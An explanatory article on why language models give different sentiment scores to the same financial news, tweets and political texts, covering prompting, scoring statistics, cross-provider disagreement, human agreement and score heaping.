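# Why language models disagree about sentiment, and how the choice of model changes results

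## How a language model produces a sentiment score

Sentiment analysis assigns a text a number or category for how positive or negative it is. Economists use these sentiment scores to study how news moves markets, investors to choose trades, and social scientists to follow opinion in online posts. Programs that counted words once did most of the scoring. Researchers now often use a large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, and instruct it to judge the text. A model used this way is called a labelling model. Two labelling models often give the same text different scores, so a finding based on the scores can depend on which model the researcher chose.

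### From headline to number

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, set out a procedure that later studies have copied. They give ChatGPT a prompt that assigns it the role of a financial expert and includes a headline, such as "Rimini Street Fined $630,000 in Case Against Oracle". They ask it to answer YES if the headline is good for Oracle's share price in the short term, NO if it is bad and UNKNOWN if that is uncertain, and then to explain the answer in one sentence.

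The model receives all of this as a single string. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write the string as the instructions, the context, the question, the text and the permitted labels joined end to end. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a raw number $z_t$ for every token $t$ that could come next. A function called softmax turns the raw numbers into probabilities:

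$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the most probable token. Suppose the raw numbers for YES, UNKNOWN and NO are 2, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of YES rises to 87%. To make their results as reproducible as possible, Lopez-Lira and Tang set the temperature to 0, which in practice means always taking the most probable token. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, point out that users cannot control the temperature of many reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, so some randomness remains.

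Only the most probable label is scored, with YES as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO as −1, so most of the information in the probabilities is lost. A headline with 95% on YES scores 1, as does one with 41% on YES, 39% on UNKNOWN and 20% on NO. If a change of wording moves two points of probability from YES to UNKNOWN in the second headline, its score drops from 1 to 0. A token-weighted score, which averages the labels by their probabilities, would barely move. Camuffo and colleagues warn about this kind of flip near a decision boundary.

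The order of the label and the explanation also matters. Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt puts the label first, and because a model generates text from left to right, the explanation cannot have influenced the label. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) includes versions of the same prompt in which the model reasons step by step before giving the label, so the label depends on that reasoning.

Other researchers ask for a number directly. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models transcripts of companies' earnings calls, a definition of sentiment and a scale such as −1 to +1. They asked for a score, a confidence level and a justification. The model generates the score as text, so a script has to extract it from the reply. Across the study's thirteen measures, extraction failed for 98 of 177,086 scores, mostly because replies from Meta's Llama model had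 hit the output limit.

The last step is to match scores to trading days. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, used the Oracle prompt with GPT-3.5 and averaged the scores of all of a company's headlines within one market period. A headline from between 4 p.m. and 6 a.m. counted towards a trade from the next opening price to the next close. A daytime headline counted towards a trade from that day's close to the following one. If Oracle had three overnight headlines with scores of 1, 0 and 0, its morning score would be 0.33. An average of 0 is harder to interpret, because it can come from two uncertain headlines or from one good headline and one bad one.

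### Word lists, classifiers and prompted models

Prompting a general model is the newest of three approaches, and the older two remain in use, often as the yardstick for the newest.

Word-list methods score a text by looking up its words in a list. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built a list for social media. They had ten people rate each candidate word, abbreviation and emoticon from −4 to +4, and kept just over 7,500 of them. "Good" has a value of 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5, and five rules adjust the total for grammar and emphasis. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed that finance needs a different list. In 50,115 annual reports, almost three-quarters of the words that a general-purpose Harvard list counted as negative were words like "tax", "cost" and "liability", which are usually neutral accounting terms in a company report. Their replacement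 list has 2,337 negative words.

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) trained BERT, an earlier language model, further on financial text and adapted it to classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The labels came mainly from Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 4,800 sentences from financial news that 16 people with a business background annotated. What the model counts as "positive" is fixed once training ends.

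A prompted general model needs no labelled examples, and the researcher can change the definition of sentiment by rewriting a sentence.

*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compares four sentiment tools on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences whose annotators agreed unanimously. VADER matched the human label 57.1% of the time, the Loughran-McDonald list 64.3%, FinBERT 97.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 93.6%. About 61% of those sentences are neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have been more accurate than VADER. FinBERT's lead over Claude may partly reflect its training on PhraseBank.

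### Tone and price effect

The tools also differ in what they measure. Boustanifar and Mansouri define sentiment in their prompt as the positivity or negativity that the text expresses, which is its tone. Lopez-Lira and Tang ask the model about the likely effect on a share price, but they also call the result sentiment.

The tone of a news item and its effect on the share price can point in opposite directions. McHugh (2026), in *'Much better than feared outcome'*, reported that Volkswagen's shares rose 6% on 4 September 2026 after its board approved a plan to cut 50,000 jobs and phase out four German factories. A headline about the job cuts alone would be negative in tone. Investors were pleased because the board had rejected the plan in July and they had doubted that it could ever pass. The headline "Volkswagen to cut 50,000 jobs" doesn't include that history, so a model judging the effect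 on the share price has to draw on its training for the market's expectations or do without them.

The question about price must also name a company. The Rimini Street fine is bad news for Rimini Street and, if anything, good news for Oracle. A word list that counts "fined" as negative gives the headline the same score for both companies.

A sentiment model learns the definition of sentiment used to label its training data. According to *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis in Document* (2021), the PhraseBank annotators judged whether each sentence would move the share price up, down or not at all. A "positive" score from the FinBERT trained on those labels is therefore closer to a price judgement than to a measure of tone, which is how the model is usually described. The name FinBERT does little to show which definition applies, because *FinBERT* (2020) presents a separate model with the same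 name, and its experiments include 10,000 analyst-report sentences that annotators had labelled for the analyst's opinion.

Some of the large gaps between tools probably arise because the tools define sentiment differently. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample of 67,586 headlines, the ChatGPT score had a correlation below 0.28 with the sentiment score of RavenPack, a commercial news-data vendor. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) compared FinBERT with a Llama model and found that they disagreed on 53.5% of news articles. Even on merger news, where they agreed most, they disagreed on 39.4%. The paper attributes this to differences between an article's surface tone and the meaning of the event. That may be right, but the comparison had only two categories, positive and everything else, so an article that one model labelled mildly positive and the other neutral counted as a full disagreement. Much of the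 53.5% could come from differences in how positive an article had to be for each model to label it positive.

### Level, responsiveness and text-specific disagreement

It helps to have a way of separating a different starting point from a different reading. A simple one is to write the score $s$ that a model gives a text as

$$s = a + b\theta + e$$

where $\theta$ is the text's true sentiment under some stated definition. The level $a$ sets how high the model's scores are in general. The responsiveness $b$ is how far the score moves when the text becomes one unit more positive. Whatever is left, $e$, belongs to this model and this text.

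Three example headlines have $\theta$ values of −1, 0 and 1. Model A has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, model B has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, and $e$ is zero throughout. A score above 0.2 counts as positive, a score below −0.2 as negative, and anything between as neutral.

| True sentiment $\theta$ | Score from A | Score from B | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | negative | neutral |
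| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | neutral | positive |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | positive | positive |

B's scores average 0.2 higher than A's and vary half as much. Halving A's scores and adding 0.25 gives B's exactly, so both models rank the headlines in the same order, but their labels match on only one headline in three.

All three kinds of difference appear in real data. On the same energy news, *Beyond Polarity* (2026) found a mean score of 0.11 from a small Llama model and 0.31 from FinBERT, almost the same gap in level as between A and B. Bisharat and Hean's scores for 221 earnings announcements had a standard deviation of 0.255 with Google's Gemma 3 and 0.548 with Mistral. This looks like a difference in responsiveness, but a large $e$ also widens the spread, and the standard deviation alone cannot separate the two. An example of $e$ comes from *Mamba Outpaces Reformer in Stock Prediction with Sentiments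 from Top Ten LLMs* (2025), which lists scores from ten models on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine of them scored the headline "Apple Releases iOS 18.4.1 With Bug Fixes" between 0.2 and 0.4, while GPT-4o gave it 0.7. On a headline about Elon Musk, GPT-4o's 0.1 was the joint lowest of the ten, so a general tendency to score high does not explain the 0.7.

Researchers cannot observe $\theta$ directly, so without trusted human readings they can estimate only how models differ from one another. The equation also assumes that scores are linear in $\theta$, and that $\theta$ follows a single definition of sentiment. If A scores tone while B scores price effect, the Volkswagen headline will produce a large $e$ even if both models did their own task perfectly.

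### What correlation, kappa and dispersion detect

Researchers usually summarise agreement with one of three statistics, and each responds to different parts of the equation.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Only text-specific disagreement lowers it. Differences in level don't affect it, and neither do differences in responsiveness as long as $b$ is positive, which is why A and B have a correlation of exactly 1.

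Cohen's kappa works on labels. It compares the observed share of matching labels, $p_o$, with the share $p_e$ that would match by chance, given how often each model uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The labels from A and B match on a third of the headlines. A uses each label a third of the time, while B uses neutral a third of the time and positive the rest, so we would expect the same match rate by chance. Kappa is therefore 0, even though the two models' scores are perfectly correlated. Kappa changes only when a score crosses a cut-off. In its basic form, it also counts a disagreement between positive and negative the same as one between positive and neutral.

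Dispersion is the standard deviation of the scores that several models give to one text. For two models it is half the gap between their scores, so here it is 0.3 for the bad headline and 0.1 for each of the others. It measures how much the scores differ, whatever the cause. Someone who took high dispersion as a sign of ambiguity would single out the bad headline, even though the whole gap comes from $a$ and $b$. Boustanifar and Mansouri avoid this problem in part of their work by first rescaling each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After this rescaling, the dispersion between A and B is zero for all three headlines.

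Now suppose B makes an error of $e = -0.4$ on the middle headline, so its score drops from 0.3 to −0.1. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.87. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.5, because both models now label the headline neutral. Dispersion stays at 0.1, because B moves from 0.2 above A to 0.2 below it. The same error can therefore lower measured agreement, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the statistic.

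A single figure for "agreement" can therefore mislead. For sentiment in earnings calls, Boustanifar and Mansouri report a high average rank correlation between models, 0.85, but the dispersion of the raw scores within a call averaged 0.48 of the standard deviation of all the scores. They also split the variance into a part common to all models, a part for each model's level, and a remainder. The common part was 74%. Their split has no term for $b$, so the remainder includes differences in responsiveness as well as true differences of reading.

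These statistics also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The seven models' average sentiment score had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Loughran-McDonald word count for the same calls. One of the two may be a poor measure of tone, or they may measure different things, and the 0.85 correlation between the models doesn't help determine which is true.

### Forecasting an outcome and measuring a concept

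How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish prediction problems, which use the text to forecast something else, such as a share's return after a headline, from estimation problems, in which the score represents a concept in the text. They define the concept by the procedure the researcher would use with unlimited time and money, typically having an expert read every text carefully.

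A score can be useful in a forecast without accurately measuring anything, as long as it carries information about the outcome. A regression of returns on A's scores makes exactly the same predictions as one on B's, because the fitted intercept and slope adjust for the differences in level and responsiveness. A fixed trading rule does not adjust for them. A fund that buys whenever the score passes 0.2 buys after one of the three headlines with A and after two with B. The way to test a forecast is to compare it with the outcome, provided that the model's training data did not already contain that outcome.

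A model that labels sentiment accurately may still fail to forecast returns. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) argues that recognising bearish language in a clean sentence is a different task from mapping many noisy articles to a future price. Several of Bisharat and Hean's twelve tools produced scores that tracked how far earnings had beaten or missed expectations, but none produced scores with a significant relation to next-day returns, even those with near-perfect marks on PhraseBank. Their sample covers only 15 large companies, so it could easily miss a weak relation. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no link between the summed tone of a stock's recent headlines and its return over the next week. Stocks did underperform a fund that tracks the US market by 0.79% the day after headlines labelled as new, bad earnings news. These two results cover different horizons,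 so the comparison is not clean, but it fits the view that tone and price-relevant news are separate.

When a sentiment score is used as a measurement, both its level and its responsiveness affect the result. A researcher who wants the share of positive headlines gets one-third from A and two-thirds from B. A researcher who estimates how much returns rise per unit of sentiment gets a coefficient twice as large from B as from A, for the same headlines and returns. Share prices cannot show which answer is nearer the truth, because sentiment is defined by careful reading. Ludwig and colleagues therefore call for a validation sample, a small set of texts labelled by the trusted procedure. Without one, label errors can distort the estimates unnoticed.

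## How far models disagree about the same news and posts

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, put the same question about the same headlines to language models from six providers. Their sample has 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 about 3,895 companies listed in the US. The prompt resembles Lopez-Lira and Tang's, but it covers the effect on the share price over the next day, the next week and the next month. The model answers in a table with one row for each period, containing a label (GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN), a score from 0 to 100 and a reason in under 30 words. Scores from 41 to 60 mean neutral or mixed. The temperature was 0.

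The study covered six providers but only five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The sixth provider, Microsoft's Azure cloud service, also runs GPT-4o mini, and Cheng and colleagues included it as a stand-in for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. All five models are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and have newer successors, so the size of the disagreement may well be different today.

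### Dispersion between providers and between horizons

Cheng and colleagues calculated the dispersion of the six scores for each headline, then averaged it over all the headlines.

| Score from 0 to 100 | Next day | Next week | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.2 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
| Mean dispersion between providers | 8.4 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of the six-provider average across headlines | 13.7 | 10.1 | 7.2 |

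The dispersion is reported as 13%, 31% and 15% of the mean score, but these percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale. If the scale ran from −50 to +50, the same answers would have a next-day mean of 15.2, and the dispersion would be 55% of that mean.

The last row of the table is a better yardstick because it shows how much the average score varies between headlines. Scores for the next day vary more between headlines than between providers rating the same headline, but the reverse is true for the next week and the next month.

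The same pattern appears in the labels. For the next day, all six providers answered GOOD on at least half of the headlines. This agreement is a little less meaningful than it seems, because GOOD was the usual answer and models that favour the same label will often match by chance. For the next week, the six labels were identical on fewer than a quarter of the headlines. The median headline had a split as wide as three BAD, two UNKNOWN and one GOOD.

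A single provider's scores for one headline also differ between the three horizons, with an average standard deviation of 14.8. That is about as large as the spread between providers for the next week and almost twice as large as for the next day. So changing "next day" to "next week" in the question changes a score at least as much as changing the provider does. Some of this variation is expected, because news can be good for a share tomorrow and bad for it over a month. But much of it has little to do with the individual headline, because the mean score over the whole sample also changes, from 65 for the next day to 46 for the next week and 56 for the next month. Those three means alone have a standard deviation of 9.4.

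### The AMC headline

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a headline about the cinema chain AMC: "AMC sells stake in Saudi Arabia joint venture, shifts to licensing partnership".

| Provider and model | Next day | Next week | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | GOOD, 70 | BAD, 40 | UNKNOWN, 50 |
| Azure, GPT-4o mini | GOOD, 70 | BAD, 40 | UNKNOWN, 50 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | BAD, 40 | UNKNOWN, 50 | GOOD, 70 |
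| Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash | BAD, 35 | UNKNOWN, 50 | GOOD, 70 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | GOOD, 75 | BAD, 30 | UNKNOWN, 50 |
| Mistral, 7B | GOOD, 75 | UNKNOWN, 50 | BAD, 30 |
| Dispersion of the scores | 18.3 | 8.2 | 15.1 |

Four providers' models predicted a gain the next day, citing the change of strategy or the cash from the sale. Gemini answered BAD because of the lost revenue, and OpenAI did so because investors may dislike a divestment. Each is a sensible reading of a headline that gives neither the price of the stake nor the terms of the licence.

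Ambiguity can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because GPT-4o mini gave different answers through two providers. It scored the headline 70 through Azure and 40 through OpenAI, and its labels differed at every horizon. The Azure answers exactly match those of Claude 3 Haiku. Cheng and colleagues note that users often get different outputs from the two services, and they attribute this to differences in system prompts (standing instructions that the service adds), deployment and post-processing. This example covers only one headline, so it doesn't show how often the same model's scores differ this much between providers.

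Every provider used each of the three labels exactly once, and three of the six gave them in the order the prompt lists them: GOOD, BAD, UNKNOWN. The averages over the full sample follow the same sequence, with the highest for the next day, the lowest for the next week and the next month in between. The models may have been partly following the order of the list. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it describes the next week as the time of "analyst and investor response", and four of the six AMC explanations for that week are about what analysts will think. Repeating the test with the labels in a different order, or with one horizon per prompt, would help to separate these effects from any real assessment of how news plays out over a month.

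The AMC headline isn't typical either. Its next-day dispersion of 18.3 is close to the top tenth of the sample, which starts at 19.2, but its next-week dispersion among providers is lower than that of three-quarters of the headlines.

### Which headlines divide the models

To find out what kinds of news cause disagreement, Cheng and colleagues converted the scores to the prompt's five bands, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They then regressed the spread of the bands on features of the headline and the company. In scores for the next day, the providers disagreed more about headlines with a low average score, news released overnight, and short, simple headlines.

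The last of these findings is the opposite of what one would expect from human readers, who tend to struggle with complex text. The complexity measure combines the number of words with the share of difficult ones, so a complex headline is usually longer and may contain more of the story. For the next month the pattern reverses, and the providers disagree more about complex headlines. Cheng and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this. One possibility is that the extra detail in a longer headline clarifies what happened but not what will follow from it.

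The finding on negative news also reverses for the next week and the next month, when the providers disagree more about headlines with a high average score. Arithmetic might explain all three results. The usual next-day answer is GOOD, and six GOODs have the highest possible average and no dispersion. If one provider departs from GOOD, the average falls and the dispersion rises, so low averages go with disagreement. For the next week the average label is on the BAD side of UNKNOWN, and for the next month it is close to UNKNOWN, with few headlines below it. At both horizons, a departure from the usual answer tends to raise the average. If this is right, the regression shows only that dispersion is low when the providers give their usual answer, and it is little evidence on whether bad news is harder to interpret.

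The characteristics of the company had no consistent effect. Even the spread of professional analysts' earnings forecasts, which ought to matter if dispersion reflects real uncertainty, had no detectable relation to disagreement between the providers for the next day. At the longer horizons, the providers disagreed slightly *less* about companies whose forecasts differed more. This result fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' use of dispersion as a proxy for disagreement among investors when they relate it to returns.

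### Systematic differences or noise

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from systematic differences in causal reasoning and is not merely noise. This matters because a researcher can measure a model's consistent lean towards UNKNOWN and adjust for it, but can only average out random variation over repeated attempts.

Cheng and colleagues took the 1,000 headlines with the highest label dispersion from each year. They used a second prompt to condense each explanation into a cause and an effect of at most five words each, such as "Licensing shift" and "Positive market reaction". They turned these phrases into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of providers, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity between causes was 0.391 when two providers gave the same label and 0.295 when their labels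 differed. For effects, the figures were 0.370 and 0.250. Both gaps are statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels differ because the reasoning differs.

Similar explanations don't show that the labels have a common source. The label comes first, as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt, so a model that has just generated BAD will go on to generate a reason why the news is bad. Suppose two models each labelled the AMC headline by tossing a coin. After GOOD they would mention the licensing deal, and after BAD they would mention the lost revenue. Their reasons would therefore be more alike when their labels matched than when they differed, which is the pattern in the data.

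The second prompt adds to the problem because it contains the label. It asks for the causal statement that explains a GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN and then supplies the explanation. Claude's stated reason for its next-day GOOD was that the licensing shift would be seen as a positive strategic move. That reason doesn't mention the market, but the second prompt produced the effect "Positive market reaction". Nearly all the AMC effects restate the label in this way, with positive outcomes for GOOD, negative ones for BAD and a "mixed market reaction" for most of the UNKNOWNs. This could be why the gap in similarity is larger for effects than for causes.

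The test is also limited to the 2,000 headlines on which the models disagreed most. These will include headlines where random errors happened to be largest, so findings from the explanations may not apply to the rest of the sample.

Labels broken down by topic give better evidence of a systematic difference between models. Cheng and colleagues sorted the causes into six topics by keyword and compared the labels each provider gave to each topic. Gemini and Mistral were more likely to label technological causes GOOD, while Claude tended to label them BAD. For corporate governance, Claude and Gemini chose UNKNOWN more often, and both copies of GPT-4o mini chose GOOD. Random errors should mostly cancel out over many headlines, so they are unlikely to explain persistent leans like these.

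The difference may not come from causal reasoning. A model may answer UNKNOWN more often about corporate governance simply because it does so about every topic. The topics also contain different headlines for different providers, because each provider's own explanation determines a headline's topic. If Claude cites technology mainly when a product has failed and Gemini cites it mainly when one has launched, their labels will differ even if they agree on what technology news means.

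The two copies of GPT-4o mini, one from OpenAI and one from Azure, allow a rough check on whether differences come from the model itself. When Cheng and colleagues mapped the providers by the causes and effects they gave, the two copies were close together and Claude was apart from all the others. This suggests that a model has a recognisable style of explanation. But when the effect concerned a company's competitive position, OpenAI's copy leaned towards GOOD and Azure's towards UNKNOWN. That difference can't come from the model alone, and some of the other leanings may be equally accidental.

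A researcher could get a proper baseline by sending each headline to each model several times and comparing the spread between runs with the spread between models. Cheng and colleagues have one answer per provider, so their data can't separate the two. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) includes repeated runs for a related task, in which seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each version of the task. The median Fleiss' kappa between runs, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.91. The estimated share of offensive tweets changed much more from model to model than from run to run.

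Noise was therefore a minor part of the disagreement for most of those models. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, and its kappas between runs ranged from 0.19 to 0.80. Cheng and colleagues used a Llama 3 model of the same size, so at least one of their six columns of scores could be fairly noisy. Most of the disagreement they found is probably systematic, meaning that the models would give largely the same answers if run again. The evidence that this disagreement comes from causal reasoning is much weaker, and a good deal of it could come from how readily each model outputs GOOD or UNKNOWN.

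### Oil news

*Beyond Polarity*, which found the gap in mean score between Llama and FinBERT described earlier, also shows how the score distributions differ. It covers 8,639 energy news articles from 2020 to 2025. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B, both since superseded, scored the articles from −1 to +1 using the same prompt. FinBERT and the data vendor AlphaVantage provided scores for comparison.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B | FinBERT | AlphaVantage |
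|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Upper quartile | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o and FinBERT have almost the same mean score, but FinBERT's median is more than twice as high. Comparing only averages would miss this difference. FinBERT's score comes from the probabilities of its three classes, which tend to be close to 0 or 1, so most of its scores lie near the ends of the scale. A tail of strongly negative articles pulls its mean down close to GPT-4o's. Gemma 3 and Mistral show a similar difference in spread on earnings announcements.

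Llama scored 41.7% of the articles exactly 0. If any score above zero counts as positive, Llama rated no more than half of the articles positive, while GPT-4o rated more than half positive. Some of Llama's zeros may not be judgements of sentiment. The prompt's instructions were to leave the score blank if an article had almost nothing to do with energy markets, and a small model might easily write 0 instead.

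The correlations between pairs of models' scores ranged from 0.47, for Llama and FinBERT, to 0.68, for GPT-4o and Llama. These figures reflect disagreement about particular texts, plus some distortion because FinBERT's scores cluster at the ends of the scale. Even at 0.68, one model's scores account for less than half of the variance in the other's. Boustanifar and Mansouri found a considerably higher average of 0.85 for earnings calls, but they used rank correlations and much longer texts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

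The correlation between the two language models' scores was lower for weekly averages, at 0.53, than for single articles. If the disagreement were independent noise in each article, averaging should have kept the correlation at least as high, and raised it if the articles in a week shared a common mood. One likely reason for the drop is that the weekly averages weight articles by relevance, and each model rated relevance itself, so the models differed in how much each article counted as well as in how they scored it.

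### Tweets, and how far people agree

Some of this disagreement might come from the texts themselves. If people can't agree on whether a post is positive, the models have no single right answer to converge on.

Jayanetti (2025), in *A Battle of Opinions*, had six people label 100 tweets about safety in Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.385, which is conventionally considered only "fair". Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. Merging positive with neutral raised the overall kappa to 0.45, and merging negative with neutral raised it to 0.48. These numbers are rough because they come from only 100 tweets.

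Jayanetti also ran three automated tools on the tweets: VADER, a Python library called TextBlob, and a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model whose training data included about 58 million tweets. The RoBERTa classifier agreed with the six people more than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.38. This is probably because a classifier trained on many people's labels learns something close to the typical reading, while each person adds their own quirks. Many of those quirks cancel out in the majority vote of the six, and the classifier's kappa with that vote was 0.73. VADER and TextBlob stayed below 0.40.

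People often disagree about the sentiment of short texts, but how much they disagree depends heavily on the task. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two coders labelled 153 news items, mostly about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Their kappa was 0.37 with three categories, mainly because they disagreed about whether headlines on the official response were neutral or positive. With two categories, it rose to 0.78. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.73 between annotators for comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh.

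Language models often agree with one another more than people do. For *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), three people and three language models classified the same 225 articles about political pressure on the US central bank, a task that calls for judgement similar to classifying sentiment. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 among the people and 0.74 among the models. But in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which covers the stance of written answers on political topics, the average correlation was almost the same among people (0.77) as among models (0.79).

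Newer models also show this pattern. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on diagnosing pupils' difficulties from maths tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with each other far more than with people. Their kappas with the human consensus were between 0.52 and 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 between the two human raters before they discussed their differences.

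*Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) compared a language model's labels for 400 messages with those of one human annotator. They differed on 56 messages, and in 49 of those the model chose negative where the annotator chose neutral. Several models that shared this lean toward negative labels would agree with one another on most of these 49 messages while disagreeing with the annotator.

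Comparing a model with a human majority makes it look better than comparing it with individual annotators. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) used GPT-5, also since superseded, to label financial tweets in four languages as positive or negative. Its agreement with the majority of three annotators was 0.80, against 0.67 to 0.71 between the annotators themselves. But a majority vote is more stable than one person's labels, so even a model no better than a typical annotator would agree with the majority more often than two annotators agree with each other. Averaging human ratings has the same effect. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the rank correlation between language models' sentiment scores and the mean of several human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.95, far above what the tweet raters' agreement with each other would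 suggest.

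## How a judgement becomes a number on a scale

Every score for the AMC headline was a multiple of five, although the scale ran from 0 to 100. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls this heaping, meaning that a model's scores concentrate on a few numbers. Models heap on different numbers, so two models can judge a headline the same way and still give it different scores. Suppose a careful reader would give a headline 65. A model that mostly outputs 60 or 80 will give it 60, and a model that mostly outputs 50, 70 or 75 will give it 70. Under the bands in Cheng and colleagues' prompt, 60 is neutral and 70 is positive, so the labels would differ too.

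### Heaping

Licht and colleagues had five models rate political texts from 1 to 9. Three were Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba and two were Llama 3 models from Meta, all since superseded. The models rated how much fear survey answers about immigration expressed, how negative US campaign advertisements were about the candidates, and how much grandstanding there was in statements at congressional hearings. The advertisement task is close to sentiment analysis. The researchers compared the models' ratings with scores derived from thousands of human judgements about which of two texts was more fearful, negative or grandstanding.

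The human scores for the immigration answers had two peaks, symmetrical around the middle of the scale. No model reproduced that shape. The Qwen scores were skewed, especially those from the smallest model, and the Llama scores had two peaks but were lopsided. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B used the nine-point scale almost as a two-point scale, scoring most of the texts 1 or 8.

Licht and colleagues suspect that the training data is partly responsible. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, the phrase "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each. They didn't test this explanation directly. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* reports that the scores of five newer models, from 2026, also concentrate on whole numbers and the midpoint of the scale.

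In the equation with level, responsiveness and text-specific disagreement, heaping adds to the last term even when the models read the text the same way. It also limits scale alignment, the conversion of one model's scores to another's scale. If Llama gives an 8 to both a mild attack and a vicious one, no conversion can separate them.

Models from the same family don't necessarily favour the same numbers. Agreement between the models Licht and colleagues tested was often moderate at best, even between two sizes of Qwen or two sizes of Llama. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) found a more concrete example in OpenAI's models. Their paper, *The signal is the ceiling*, comes from their own company, Dimension Labs, and uses about 10,000 comments by baseball fans to predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day out. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 matched the fan's rating exactly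 39% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini only 20%. For predictions within one point of the rating, the figures were much closer, at 69% and 61%. Most of the exact matches that the smaller model lost therefore seem to have become near misses, as one would expect if it interpreted the comments similarly but put its answers at slightly different points on the scale.

### Weighting each value by its probability

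A probability-weighted score uses all the numbers that a model might have output, not just the most probable one. It multiplies each value $k$ on the scale by the probability $P(k)$ of its token, adds up the results, and divides by the total probability on the scale:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Suppose model A has a probability of 0.55 on 4 and 0.45 on 3, and model B has the reverse. A outputs 4 and B outputs 3, a full point apart. Their weighted scores are

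$$0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times 3 = 3.55 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45 \times 4 + 0.55 \times 3 = 3.45$$

so the gap shrinks to 0.1. The division matters when some of the probability is on tokens that aren't on the scale, such as the first word of a sentence. If those tokens took 10% of A's probability and left 0.495 on 4 and 0.405 on 3, the sum would be 3.195, and dividing by 0.9 would bring it back to 3.55.

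In almost every setting that Licht and colleagues tried, weighting brought the scores closer to the human ones. But the less a model spreads its probability across the scale, the less weighting helps. If A put 0.99 on 4 and 0.01 on 3, and B did the reverse, their weighted scores would be 3.99 and 3.01, so the gap would only shrink from 1 to 0.98.

Probabilities this lopsided are common. On the immigration answers, the small and the large Llama model both output 6 far more than any other number. Weighting smoothed out the small model's scores but did much less for the large model's, because the large model usually had nearly all its probability on one value. Financial news shows the same pattern. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, report that GPT-4o's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" were often close to 0 or 1. (The three are academics, but the asset manager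 Amundi published their working paper as marketing material.)

This overconfidence distorts the distances between texts more than their order. Without examples in the prompt, the weighted scores of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B for the advertisements had almost the same rank correlation with the human scores, 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen, because Llama's weighted scores still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. A researcher could use either model to sort advertisements from least to most negative, but Qwen is the better choice for measuring how much more negative one campaign was than another.

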